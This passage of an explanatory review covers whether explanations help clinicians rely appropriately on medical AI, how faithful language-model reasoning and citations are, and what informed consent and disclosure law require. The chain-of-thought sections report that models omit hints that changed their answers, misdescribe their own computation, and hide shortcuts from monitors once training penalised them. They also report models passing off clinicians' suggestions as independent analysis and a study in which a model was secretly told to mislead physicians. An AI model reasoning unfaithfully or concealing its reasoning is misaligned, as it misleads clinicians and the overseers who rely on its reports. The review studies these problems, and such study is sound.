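Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. Accuracy was higher with heat maps in both cases, but the difference with the biased model was small enough to be chance. Even if that difference was real, the heat maps prevented only about a fifth of the drop in accuracy.

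A smaller experiment found even less evidence that explanations help. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose rare syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. A neural network diagnosed two thirds of the photographs correctly. The researchers randomly assigned the geneticists to see its predictions alone or with DeepLIFT heat maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

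| Change after seeing the AI's output | Predictions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong predictions harmed the geneticists' performance almost equally in both groups. More encouragingly, the confidence of those given explanations, rated on a five-point scale, rose more after correct predictions and fell more after wrong ones than that of the other group. With so few people, these differences could easily be chance. If they are real, they might matter in a clinic, where a doubtful geneticist can order a test, whereas everyone in the experiment had to choose an answer.

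A heat map can fail to help clinicians even when it highlights a relevant feature, as happened with a photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome. The network predicted a different syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. The heat map highlighted the child's eyebrows, which often have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. This could have led a geneticist to the right diagnosis, but accuracy fell more in the group that saw the heat map than in the group that didn't. An expert who reviewed the case noted that many clinicians may not know about this sign. The map also didn't show what was unusual about the eyebrows or which syndrome they suggested.

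Two other imaging studies found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with AI predictions, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. In a mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists were right 78% of the time after correct suggestions and wrong 72% of the time after incorrect ones. They often looked at the heat maps, sometimes before the suggestion, but the groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

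### Marking a possible bleed on a scan

The most favourable recent result comes from a study of annotated brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 readers to look for bleeding on 50 CT scans. Each reader saw every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved performance most on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

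Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives further details from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The readers were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For example, readers who would diagnose 80% of such scans correctly unaided would diagnose 88% correctly with this help. Some of that gain comes from the prediction itself rather than the annotations.

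Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This conclusion partly depends on how often the AI was right. It gave correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on ten, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. A less accurate AI could reverse the conclusion. The annotations clearly reduced under-reliance, but a safety reviewer also needs to know whether they help readers reject wrong advice.

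Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin problems. Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, and the researchers concluded that medical expertise had protected them.

However, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. They had very few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change, so the result is weak evidence that they resisted it. Relative self-reliance would be a fairer measure because it counts only cases the doctor initially got right. The explanations did not help on average either. Predictions alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points, more than any other version, although the differences between versions could be due to chance.

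### Explanations for drug doses

Treatment decisions are harder to study because doctors may disagree about the right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's recommendation and some with the recommendation plus a list of important features.

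Compared with no advice, the AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. The average shift in vasopressor dose was the same either way. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice.

This is good evidence that the explanations had little influence, but it does not show whether doctors relied on the AI appropriately. The experiment had no agreed correct dose, so a shift towards the AI might have been good or bad for the patient. Some doctors said the listed features made little physiological sense. They may have ignored the explanations for that reason, or because the recommendation alone had persuaded them as much as it could.

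One response is to make explanations fit medical knowledge better. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a network that recommends insulin doses. The method scores single features and pairs of features. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team turned their corrections into penalties in the regression that calculates the scores. With the finished system, both junior and senior clinicians became more confident. Junior clinicians also chose doses more accurately, but senior clinicians improved very little.

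An ordinary regression produces the scores that best fit the network's outputs. The penalties can move the scores away from that fit and towards what doctors expect, which makes the explanation more plausible but possibly less faithful. If the network recommended a wrong dose for a strange reason, the explanation might give a sensible reason instead. Senior clinicians' increased confidence is not reassuring either, since their accuracy hardly changed. Researchers could test whether plausible explanations hide errors by showing clinicians wrong doses with such explanations and counting how many doses they reject.

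### Why the results differ

Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that visual or case-based explanations improved understanding and diagnostic accuracy. But 22, including some of those 38, found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or causing over-reliance. These counts do not measure the size of the effects, and the studies varied greatly in quality. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

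The most convincing reason for the mixed results is that some explanations are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a brain scan and decide whether it is a bleed. But if a feature attribution gives great weight to a patient's heart rate, the doctor can confirm the heart rate but not whether it deserved that weight. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this idea, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were equally complex.

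Even good annotations help radiologists catch an AI's false alarms but not the findings it misses. A radiologist can examine a wrongly marked bleed and reject it, but a missed bleed has no mark, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan as before. Experiments should therefore report false alarms and missed findings separately. For example, *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026) found that readers with AI help detected more of the critical abnormalities on head scans but also raised more false alarms.

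Experience probably matters too, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts, so these comparisons show only associations. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians with less expertise in the task agreed with advice more often. More experienced dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues also relied on the AI less, but their gain in accuracy from it didn't clearly differ from that of colleagues with five years' experience or less. Nagendran and colleagues found almost no relationship between experience and following the AI. Experts may be better at spotting bad advice, or they may ignore more advice of every kind.

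Which mistake matters more depends on the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues compare their results with earlier work by Groh and colleagues on diagnosing skin disease. An AI that was 84% accurate reduced the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin, while one that was 47% accurate widened it. An explanation that makes doctors more likely to follow the more accurate AI could do harm with the less accurate one. A hospital should repeat the test if its patients or software change enough to affect accuracy.

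It may also matter whether people see the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. Xu and colleagues randomized the order and found that seeing the AI's diagnosis first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, although the increase was not statistically significant among the public. Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first seems a sensible precaution, but it takes time.

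The effect of time pressure is harder to assess, because none of these experiments tested doctors with and without a strict deadline. In the sepsis study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without explanations, so they may have barely looked at the explanations. Yesil notes that correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading times for brain scans either. If explanations work only when doctors stop to check them, they may help least in an emergency.

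### The argument that explanations give false reassurance

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot justify trust in individual predictions. One of their main examples is a heat map for pneumonia. The area it highlights on a chest X-ray may contain several things, some relevant to the diagnosis and some not. The map doesn't show which the network used, so doctors have to guess. They naturally assume that the network used what they would have looked for, and the map then reassures them even if the network used something else.

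Ghassemi and colleagues add that explanation methods make errors of their own, which a doctor cannot detect for a particular patient. They recommend relying on thorough validation instead, including tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data. Doctors already use some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanations useful for finding faults during development and for auditing a system as a whole.

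Doctors need help judging individual predictions because validation describes a model's performance across groups of patients. If a model is right 90% of the time, the doctor still needs to know whether a particular patient is among the other 10%. Sümer and colleagues similarly argue that it is sensible to inspect the heat map because doctors do not know in advance whether a prediction is right. This argument does not show that heat maps provide the help doctors need, and in the researchers' own experiment, the maps did not prevent the harm from wrong predictions.

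Another reply is that better explanations could overcome the problem. Sümer and colleagues suggest naming facial features instead of highlighting regions, which would address the ambiguity in the Kabuki case. Rudin goes further and prefers interpretable models, which need no separate explanation that might be wrong. A doctor would still have to recognise when such a model's reasoning did not suit a patient.

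The brain-scan annotations are the best counterexample, but they help by pointing to evidence in the patient, so they do not have to be faithful to the network. A radiologist who examines a marked spot and finds a bleed has good grounds for the diagnosis, even if the network relied on something else. Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism is therefore much weaker against explanations that lead to something the doctor can check than against those the doctor can only take on trust.

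### Evidence from working hospitals

Nearly all the evidence above comes from written cases or stored images. In practice, clinicians can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might help them catch errors. They also face interruptions and fatigue, and may worry about being sued.

Simulations come closer to real conditions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes one in which doctors examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the nurse. The AI gave sepsis advice that the researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. Other doctors who had reviewed the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of these labels. This agreement gives researchers a standard for judging treatment decisions that have no single correct dose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), another study of simulated sepsis care, doctors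 changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. This confirms that advice influences doctors at a simulated bedside, but it doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review, reports that in randomised trials with real patients, clinicians using AI found more cancers in mammography and more adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopy. The review's hypothesis is that these systems work well because they flag a region that the clinician can quickly inspect. The trials compared clinicians with and without AI, so they did not isolate the effect of an explanation. That would require comparing the same AI with and without one.

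Measures of everyday use can also be misleading. Strong and colleagues describe a sepsis alert that was evaluated partly by how often staff acted on it. A high rate might mean that the alert was usually right, or that staff obeyed it without thinking. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in their review, only four measured success by patient outcomes.

A hospital could run the missing trial on a system it already uses. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai began using He and colleagues' insulin system in December 2022, and clinicians there click a button to see the ten most important factors behind a dose. A hospital with a similar diagnostic system could record each doctor's first opinion, then show an explanation for a random half of patients. Once it knew the true diagnoses, it could calculate both reliance rates with and without explanations. Doctors would also need to be free to order more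 tests, since a good explanation might help most by prompting them to do so.

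## What changes when a language model gives its own reasons?

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from a separate procedure run on a model. A language model can also explain its answer itself, in prose. Such an explanation is much easier to read than a chart of SHAP scores, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

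### Reasoning, rationales and citations

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a patient can take ibuprofen, and it answers no. Before answering, the model may write out some reasoning, often called a chain of thought: the patient takes warfarin, ibuprofen makes bleeding on warfarin more likely, so the patient should avoid ibuprofen. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, much as notes on scrap paper help with a long sum. The doctor can also check each step, and might notice that the patient stopped taking warfarin last year.

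The text still leaves out most of the computation. Many parts of the network work at once to produce each token, and only the chosen token appears in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single line of prose can describe at most one of several routes by which the network reached its answer. The doctor may not even see the full reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that products often hide it or show a summary, which a smaller model may have written.

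A model can also write a rationale after its answer. It might contain the same sentences about warfarin, but they cannot have contributed to an answer that was already written. The doctor can check whether they are good reasons, so a rationale may justify the answer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues give an example in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schools teach.

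Citations let the doctor check whether a source exists, whether it supports the answer and whether it applies to this patient. But the model generates the list of sources too. A good citation shows that the answer agrees with the source, but it doesn't show that the model got the answer there, because the model may have learned the same fact during training.

### Planting a hint or changing a step

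Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint, much as they plant shortcuts to test feature attributions:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint such as "The correct answer is option B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to B.
4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Unless the switch to B was random variation between runs, the hint caused it, so a complete account would mention the hint. Reasoning that gives only a medical argument for B omits this cause.

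This test covers only one known influence, so a model that mentions the hint may still leave out others. Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", which suggests that something other than the stated comparison determines their answers.

Another test is to delete a step from the model's reasoning or insert a mistake, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses inserted mistakes. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model was explaining why the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" did not change its answer, so the step wasn't necessary. The model may still have used it, since networks often have more than one route to the same answer. A changed answer can also be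 misleading, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Covering part of a scan with grey squares causes the same problem.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that a hospital could easily run. The tester changes whichever factor the model gave as decisive and asks again. If the model gave warfarin as its reason for rejecting ibuprofen, the tester removes warfarin from the record. If the model still rejects ibuprofen, warfarin was not decisive, unless the patient has a second reason to avoid ibuprofen.

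Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for faithful reasoning: the steps must influence the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must be sound. The last criterion is doubtful, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be unsound. They partly concede this, saying soundness is not a strict requirement.

### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

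In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models the same way, using 498 questions and six types of hint. These models mentioned the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

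These figures also depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

Whether the reader sees the reasoning or only the final answer matters more. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers might omit it just because they are short. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer would miss most of these disclosures.

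A model's written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a short review, reports that answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems are computationally heavy or the model has been specially trained to reason. A doctor might therefore learn more from the steps of a difficult dose calculation than from those behind a diagnosis the model recognised at once.

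Unfaithful reasoning can still help people who monitor a model. If the reasoning mentions an irrelevant hint, they have something to investigate, but if it doesn't, they cannot conclude that the hint had no effect. Developers can also lose this source of information by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised shortcuts in the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

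Medical researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the latest from June 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful.

### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74%, 80% and 85% of the time respectively. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, but its accuracy still fell by 69 percentage points. The other two models' explanations almost never mentioned the hint.

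Researchers showed in 2023 that models given examples in which the right answer was always the same letter could pick up a habit of choosing that letter and then invent reasons for the choice. The three newer models hardly ever did this.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question behind every step of its reasoning. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that many of the stated reasons did not drive the answers.

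That is weak evidence, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same answer. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A model could use all three clues and still make the right diagnosis without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues add that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But each model had got only 8 to 14 questions wrong and 86 to 92 right, and overall accuracy fell slightly after the deletions.

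The hint results are more worrying because doctors routinely give models hints by saying what they suspect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues simulated this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 published cases and eight models in 21 configurations. When a simulated clinician suggested a list of diagnoses that left out the right one, the models' own lists included the right diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

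The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o recommended 77.8% of the next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Good suggestions helped all the models, though partly because the models repeated those too.

Lopez and colleagues warn that a model can present a clinician's ideas as independent analysis, even when instructed not to copy them. The clinician could easily mistake this for a second opinion. Asking for the model's view before sharing a suspicion would avoid the problem. In tests on three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to bad suggestions.

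### The CORA study

Citations seem safer because a reader can check them against a source outside the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use citations. They built a system, CORA, that searched skin-disease guidelines and a textbook before answering. One language model planned the search and searched again if it judged the results insufficient, up to three times in all. CORA then passed the ten best passages to another model, Llama 4 Scout, with instructions to answer from them and list the ones it used.

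Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Measured by the two reliance rates from the previous section, they adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The rates add up to 129%, and would add up to 100% if the physicians had followed correct and wrong advice equally often, so they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent.

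The results look less reassuring when split by whether the physician judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's judgement | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| A citation supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

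When physicians thought a citation supported CORA, they were more likely to accept its advice, right or wrong. The two rates add up to 112% in the first row and 126% in the second, so thinking the advice was supported did not help physicians tell good advice from bad.

Following supported advice was still reasonable. In the first row, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). In the second row, it was right in 50 of 75 (67%), but the physicians mostly kept their own answers. They missed 33 corrections there, compared with the 15 right answers they gave up in the first row. Unconvincing citations may therefore do harm too, although these counts don't measure how harmful each mistake would be.

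Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can seem to support an answer because it concerns the right disease or drug, even if it lacks the fact needed to settle the question. They recommend testing software that shows the reader whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

The study doesn't show that the citations caused these differences. The physicians rated support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and those the answer had already persuaded may have been more willing to see support in the passages. Also, no group saw the answer without citations, and some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

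Resistance fell from 92% of 25 decisions (95% confidence interval 79% to 100%) to 34.8% of 23 decisions (17% to 53%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with so few decisions its true size is very uncertain.

Llama 4 Scout is also well behind current models. The researchers chose it because it did best on these questions among the tested models that a hospital could run on its own computers. A stronger model would give wrong advice less often, but physicians might be no better at resisting its remaining errors.

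Conditions in a hospital could be harder in other ways. The study used only questions for which CORA rated its search results as sufficient, fewer than half of those available. It also hid the names of the sources, and the name of a respected guideline might make a weak citation more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, raised people's trust in a model's answers.

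### Displayed reasoning and deference

Lack and colleagues argue that written reasoning encourages people to defer to a model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model seem to think like a person. This resemblance leads to deference only when readers also believe that the model knows more than they do, since people often ignore each other's reasoning. Lack and colleagues mention an earlier study in which some clinicians, shown an explanation that conflicted with medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't".

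They conclude that developers and trainers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, and much of its evidence concerns older kinds of explanation. The closest evidence in the previous section is the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which a language model's written explanations produced both the largest gains and the largest losses among members of the public. This supports caution, but removing the reasons altogether would also stop a doctor from noticing that the model had misread a patient's record.

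Lack and colleagues are more convincing when they say that faithful reasoning would not solve the problem. A model could describe exactly how it reached a wrong answer and still convince the reader. Hospitals also can't count on physicians to notice when a model is steering them. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to mislead 225 physicians, and 141 of the 190 who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about it.

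The format of an explanation can change trust without improving decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 clinicians to diagnose lung conditions using a conversational system that explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text.

| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
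| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 4.17 |

Clinicians trusted highlighted text much more than a table, but their accuracy was almost the same with both, with no statistically significant differences. The task was too easy to reveal much about accuracy, because the clinicians studied each case before seeing the advice and then chose from only three diagnoses. A harder test would need to count how often they rejected wrong advice in each format.

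Patients may find it even harder to judge a model by its prose. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten members of the public to rate the three models' answers to 30 real medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the public rated all three models about equally well. The groups were small and answered different questions, but the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the public to understand.

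## Does informed consent require an explanation of the model?

Patients can usually give valid consent without knowing why a model made a particular prediction. They need to know what a treatment involves, its likely benefits and harms, and the alternatives. An explanation of the prediction can still help, mainly by exposing mistakes in the patient's record.

For consent to be valid, the patient must receive the relevant information, understand it, choose freely and have the mental capacity to decide. Explanations of the model mainly affect the first two requirements, but how a doctor presents a prediction can also affect free choice. For example, a doctor who tells a patient "the computer says you need surgery" puts pressure on them, even if the model is accurate.

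Consent to a treatment also differs from consent to the use of AI. Someone might accept an operation but object to software reading the scan. Most of the debate concerns consent to treatment.

### What a doctor could tell the patient

| Information | Example | What the patient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is involved | "Software estimated your risk of a stroke." | Ask about it or object |
| How well it works for similar people | "Of 100 patients like you with this score, about six had a stroke." | Decide how seriously to take the prediction |
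| Why it made this prediction | "Your age and blood pressure raised the score most." | Spot a mistake in the record |
| What the doctor thinks | "I would offer you the drug, but refusing it is reasonable." | Compare the advice with their own priorities |

Only the third row requires an explanation of the prediction. A hospital with an opaque model can still provide the other three.

### Do hidden reasons undermine autonomy?

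The argument that opacity undermines autonomy is strongest when a model's goal differs from the patient's. For example, a model may recommend aggressive chemotherapy because its developers trained it to maximise survival time. A patient who would rather have fewer months but spend them at home may accept the recommendation without realising that it serves a different goal.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary, and no trend over time. Those who think they are argue that patients must be able to evaluate the probabilities that affect their care, and therefore need to know which features influenced the model's output.

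The chemotherapy example supports a different requirement, that the patient know what the recommendation is meant to achieve and what it sacrifices. A SHAP chart might list tumour size and age without showing that the model was built to maximise survival. The developers chose that goal, so they can state it however opaque the model is.

Blackman and Veerapen think explanations are unnecessary for consent. They compare an opaque model's diagnosis to the diagnosis of an idiopathic illness, one whose cause nobody knows. Patients consent to treatment for such illnesses all the time, without objection in the literature. The comparison is fair as far as the patient's understanding goes. But nobody can tell the patient what caused an idiopathic illness, whereas a model's supplier may know its goal or error rates and not disclose them.

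They also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If the doctor has other grounds for the treatment, the doctor can explain them to the patient. If not, an explanation from the model is useless because the doctor can't assess it. But this dilemma doesn't account for errors in the inputs. A patient who hears that the model counted a previous heart attack can reply that it never happened, even if neither the patient nor the doctor could judge how much weight a heart attack deserves.

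### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on things they don't understand, and that accuracy matters more than explainability. Blackman and Veerapen quote his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. Others in their review add that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants although nobody fully knows how they work. If patients can consent to these drugs, the argument goes, they can consent to treatment based on an opaque but well-tested model.

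However, drug trials and model validation usually test different things. A randomised trial compares patients who are given a drug with patients who are not. If it is well run, it shows whether the drug improves outcomes. Validation compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients. It shows whether the model predicts well, but not whether patients benefit when doctors use it. The pneumonia model accurately predicted that asthma patients were at low risk, yet using it to send them home would have been dangerous.

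The nearest equivalent to a drug trial would randomly assign patients or hospitals to care with or without the model, then compare health outcomes. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) argues that trust should rest on validation and on studies of how a model affects shared decision-making. That standard is reasonable, but the review by Strong and colleagues showed that few studies of treatment decisions measure patient outcomes.

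Results may also transfer less well for models than for drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, however, poor lighting made many of the images impossible to grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the model and its data, which open reporting of its development can reveal. They add that a wrong prediction can come with a sensible-looking explanation. They suggest that doctors compare each patient with the people in the training data.

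A heat map would not have solved the problem in Thailand. Comparing patients' age and ethnicity would not have revealed it, because the cause was the lighting. The hospital needed to test the model in its own clinic. It would also need to repeat the test after each update, because a supplier can change a model overnight, while a pill's ingredients normally stay the same after its trial.

The drug comparison therefore works for a model whose use has been shown to help patients in similar settings, as long as the model hasn't changed much since. Someone deciding whether to take metformin rarely asks about its chemistry but needs to know how often it helps and what harm it can do, and patients need the same information about the model.

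An explanation might matter more to later patients than to the current one. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify everyday clinical decisions, and that the best reason to seek scientific explanations is to improve future care.

### Checking a prediction instead of explaining it

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that explanations add no ethical value when someone can check the output independently. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will order a biopsy, which is a much better way to find out whether the mole is cancerous than learning that the model reacted to its edge.

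This works well for positive results, but a doctor may not order a biopsy if the model calls the mole harmless. The error could then go unnoticed until the cancer spreads. Risk predictions are even harder to check. If a model estimates a patient's risk of stroke at 10% and no stroke follows, the estimate could have been right or much too high. Finding out which requires the outcomes of many similar patients.

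Robbins accepts that some outputs cannot be verified, such as the choice of the best job candidate. The best treatment for a particular patient is similarly hard to verify, because it depends partly on what the patient values. Robbins thinks explanations fail here too, since the model's patterns may have no equivalent in human language and nobody can check whether a translation is accurate. Robbins proposes avoiding opaque models wherever interpretability is required.

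The translation argument goes too far, because evaluators can test an explanation method by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the method finds it, and a patient can correct a wrong entry without a perfect account of the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends the more moderate view that such explanations are useful but no "silver bullet". *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making* (Gerdes, 2024) proposes combining practical, incomplete explanations with thorough validation in real clinics, so that doctor and patient can decide together.

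### What the law requires doctors to disclose

Under the standard set by the American case *Canterbury v. Spence*, doctors must disclose facts that a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision. Legal scholars disagree about whether the use of AI is such a fact.

I. Glenn Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tentatively concludes that US doctors are generally not liable for failing to mention that AI helped them form a recommendation. Cohen sees a stronger case for liability if the patient asks, if the model is especially opaque, if it plays an outsized part in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs.

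*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Michigan Law Review article, argues that the AI's judgement is itself an important fact. It notes that courts already care who makes a medical decision, for example when another surgeon steps in or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. It proposes that doctors disclose AI once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The proposal does not require a technical explanation or give patients a veto over the AI.

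Some legislators have created separate duties to disclose. The table summarises four of them as enacted.

| Law | Who must disclose | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Organisations using high-risk systems on the Act's Annex III list | That such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about the person |
| California AB 3030, from January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | That generative AI wrote a message about the patient's health, unless a licensed or certified provider reviewed it |
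| Texas SB 1188, from September 2025 | Health care practitioners | That they use AI for diagnosis |
| Texas HB 149, from January 2026 | Providers of health services or treatment | That AI is used in the service or treatment |

The European duty in Article 26(11) applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. It would generally not apply to software that reads scans, because that software usually counts as high-risk through medical-device law instead. The California law would not cover a doctor who privately consults a risk model and then explains the result in person, but the Texas laws probably would.

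None of these four duties requires a doctor to explain why the model made its prediction. EU law gives people some grounds to seek an explanation after a decision, but *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, specifies what a meaningful explanation would be in clinical practice.

### What patients want to know

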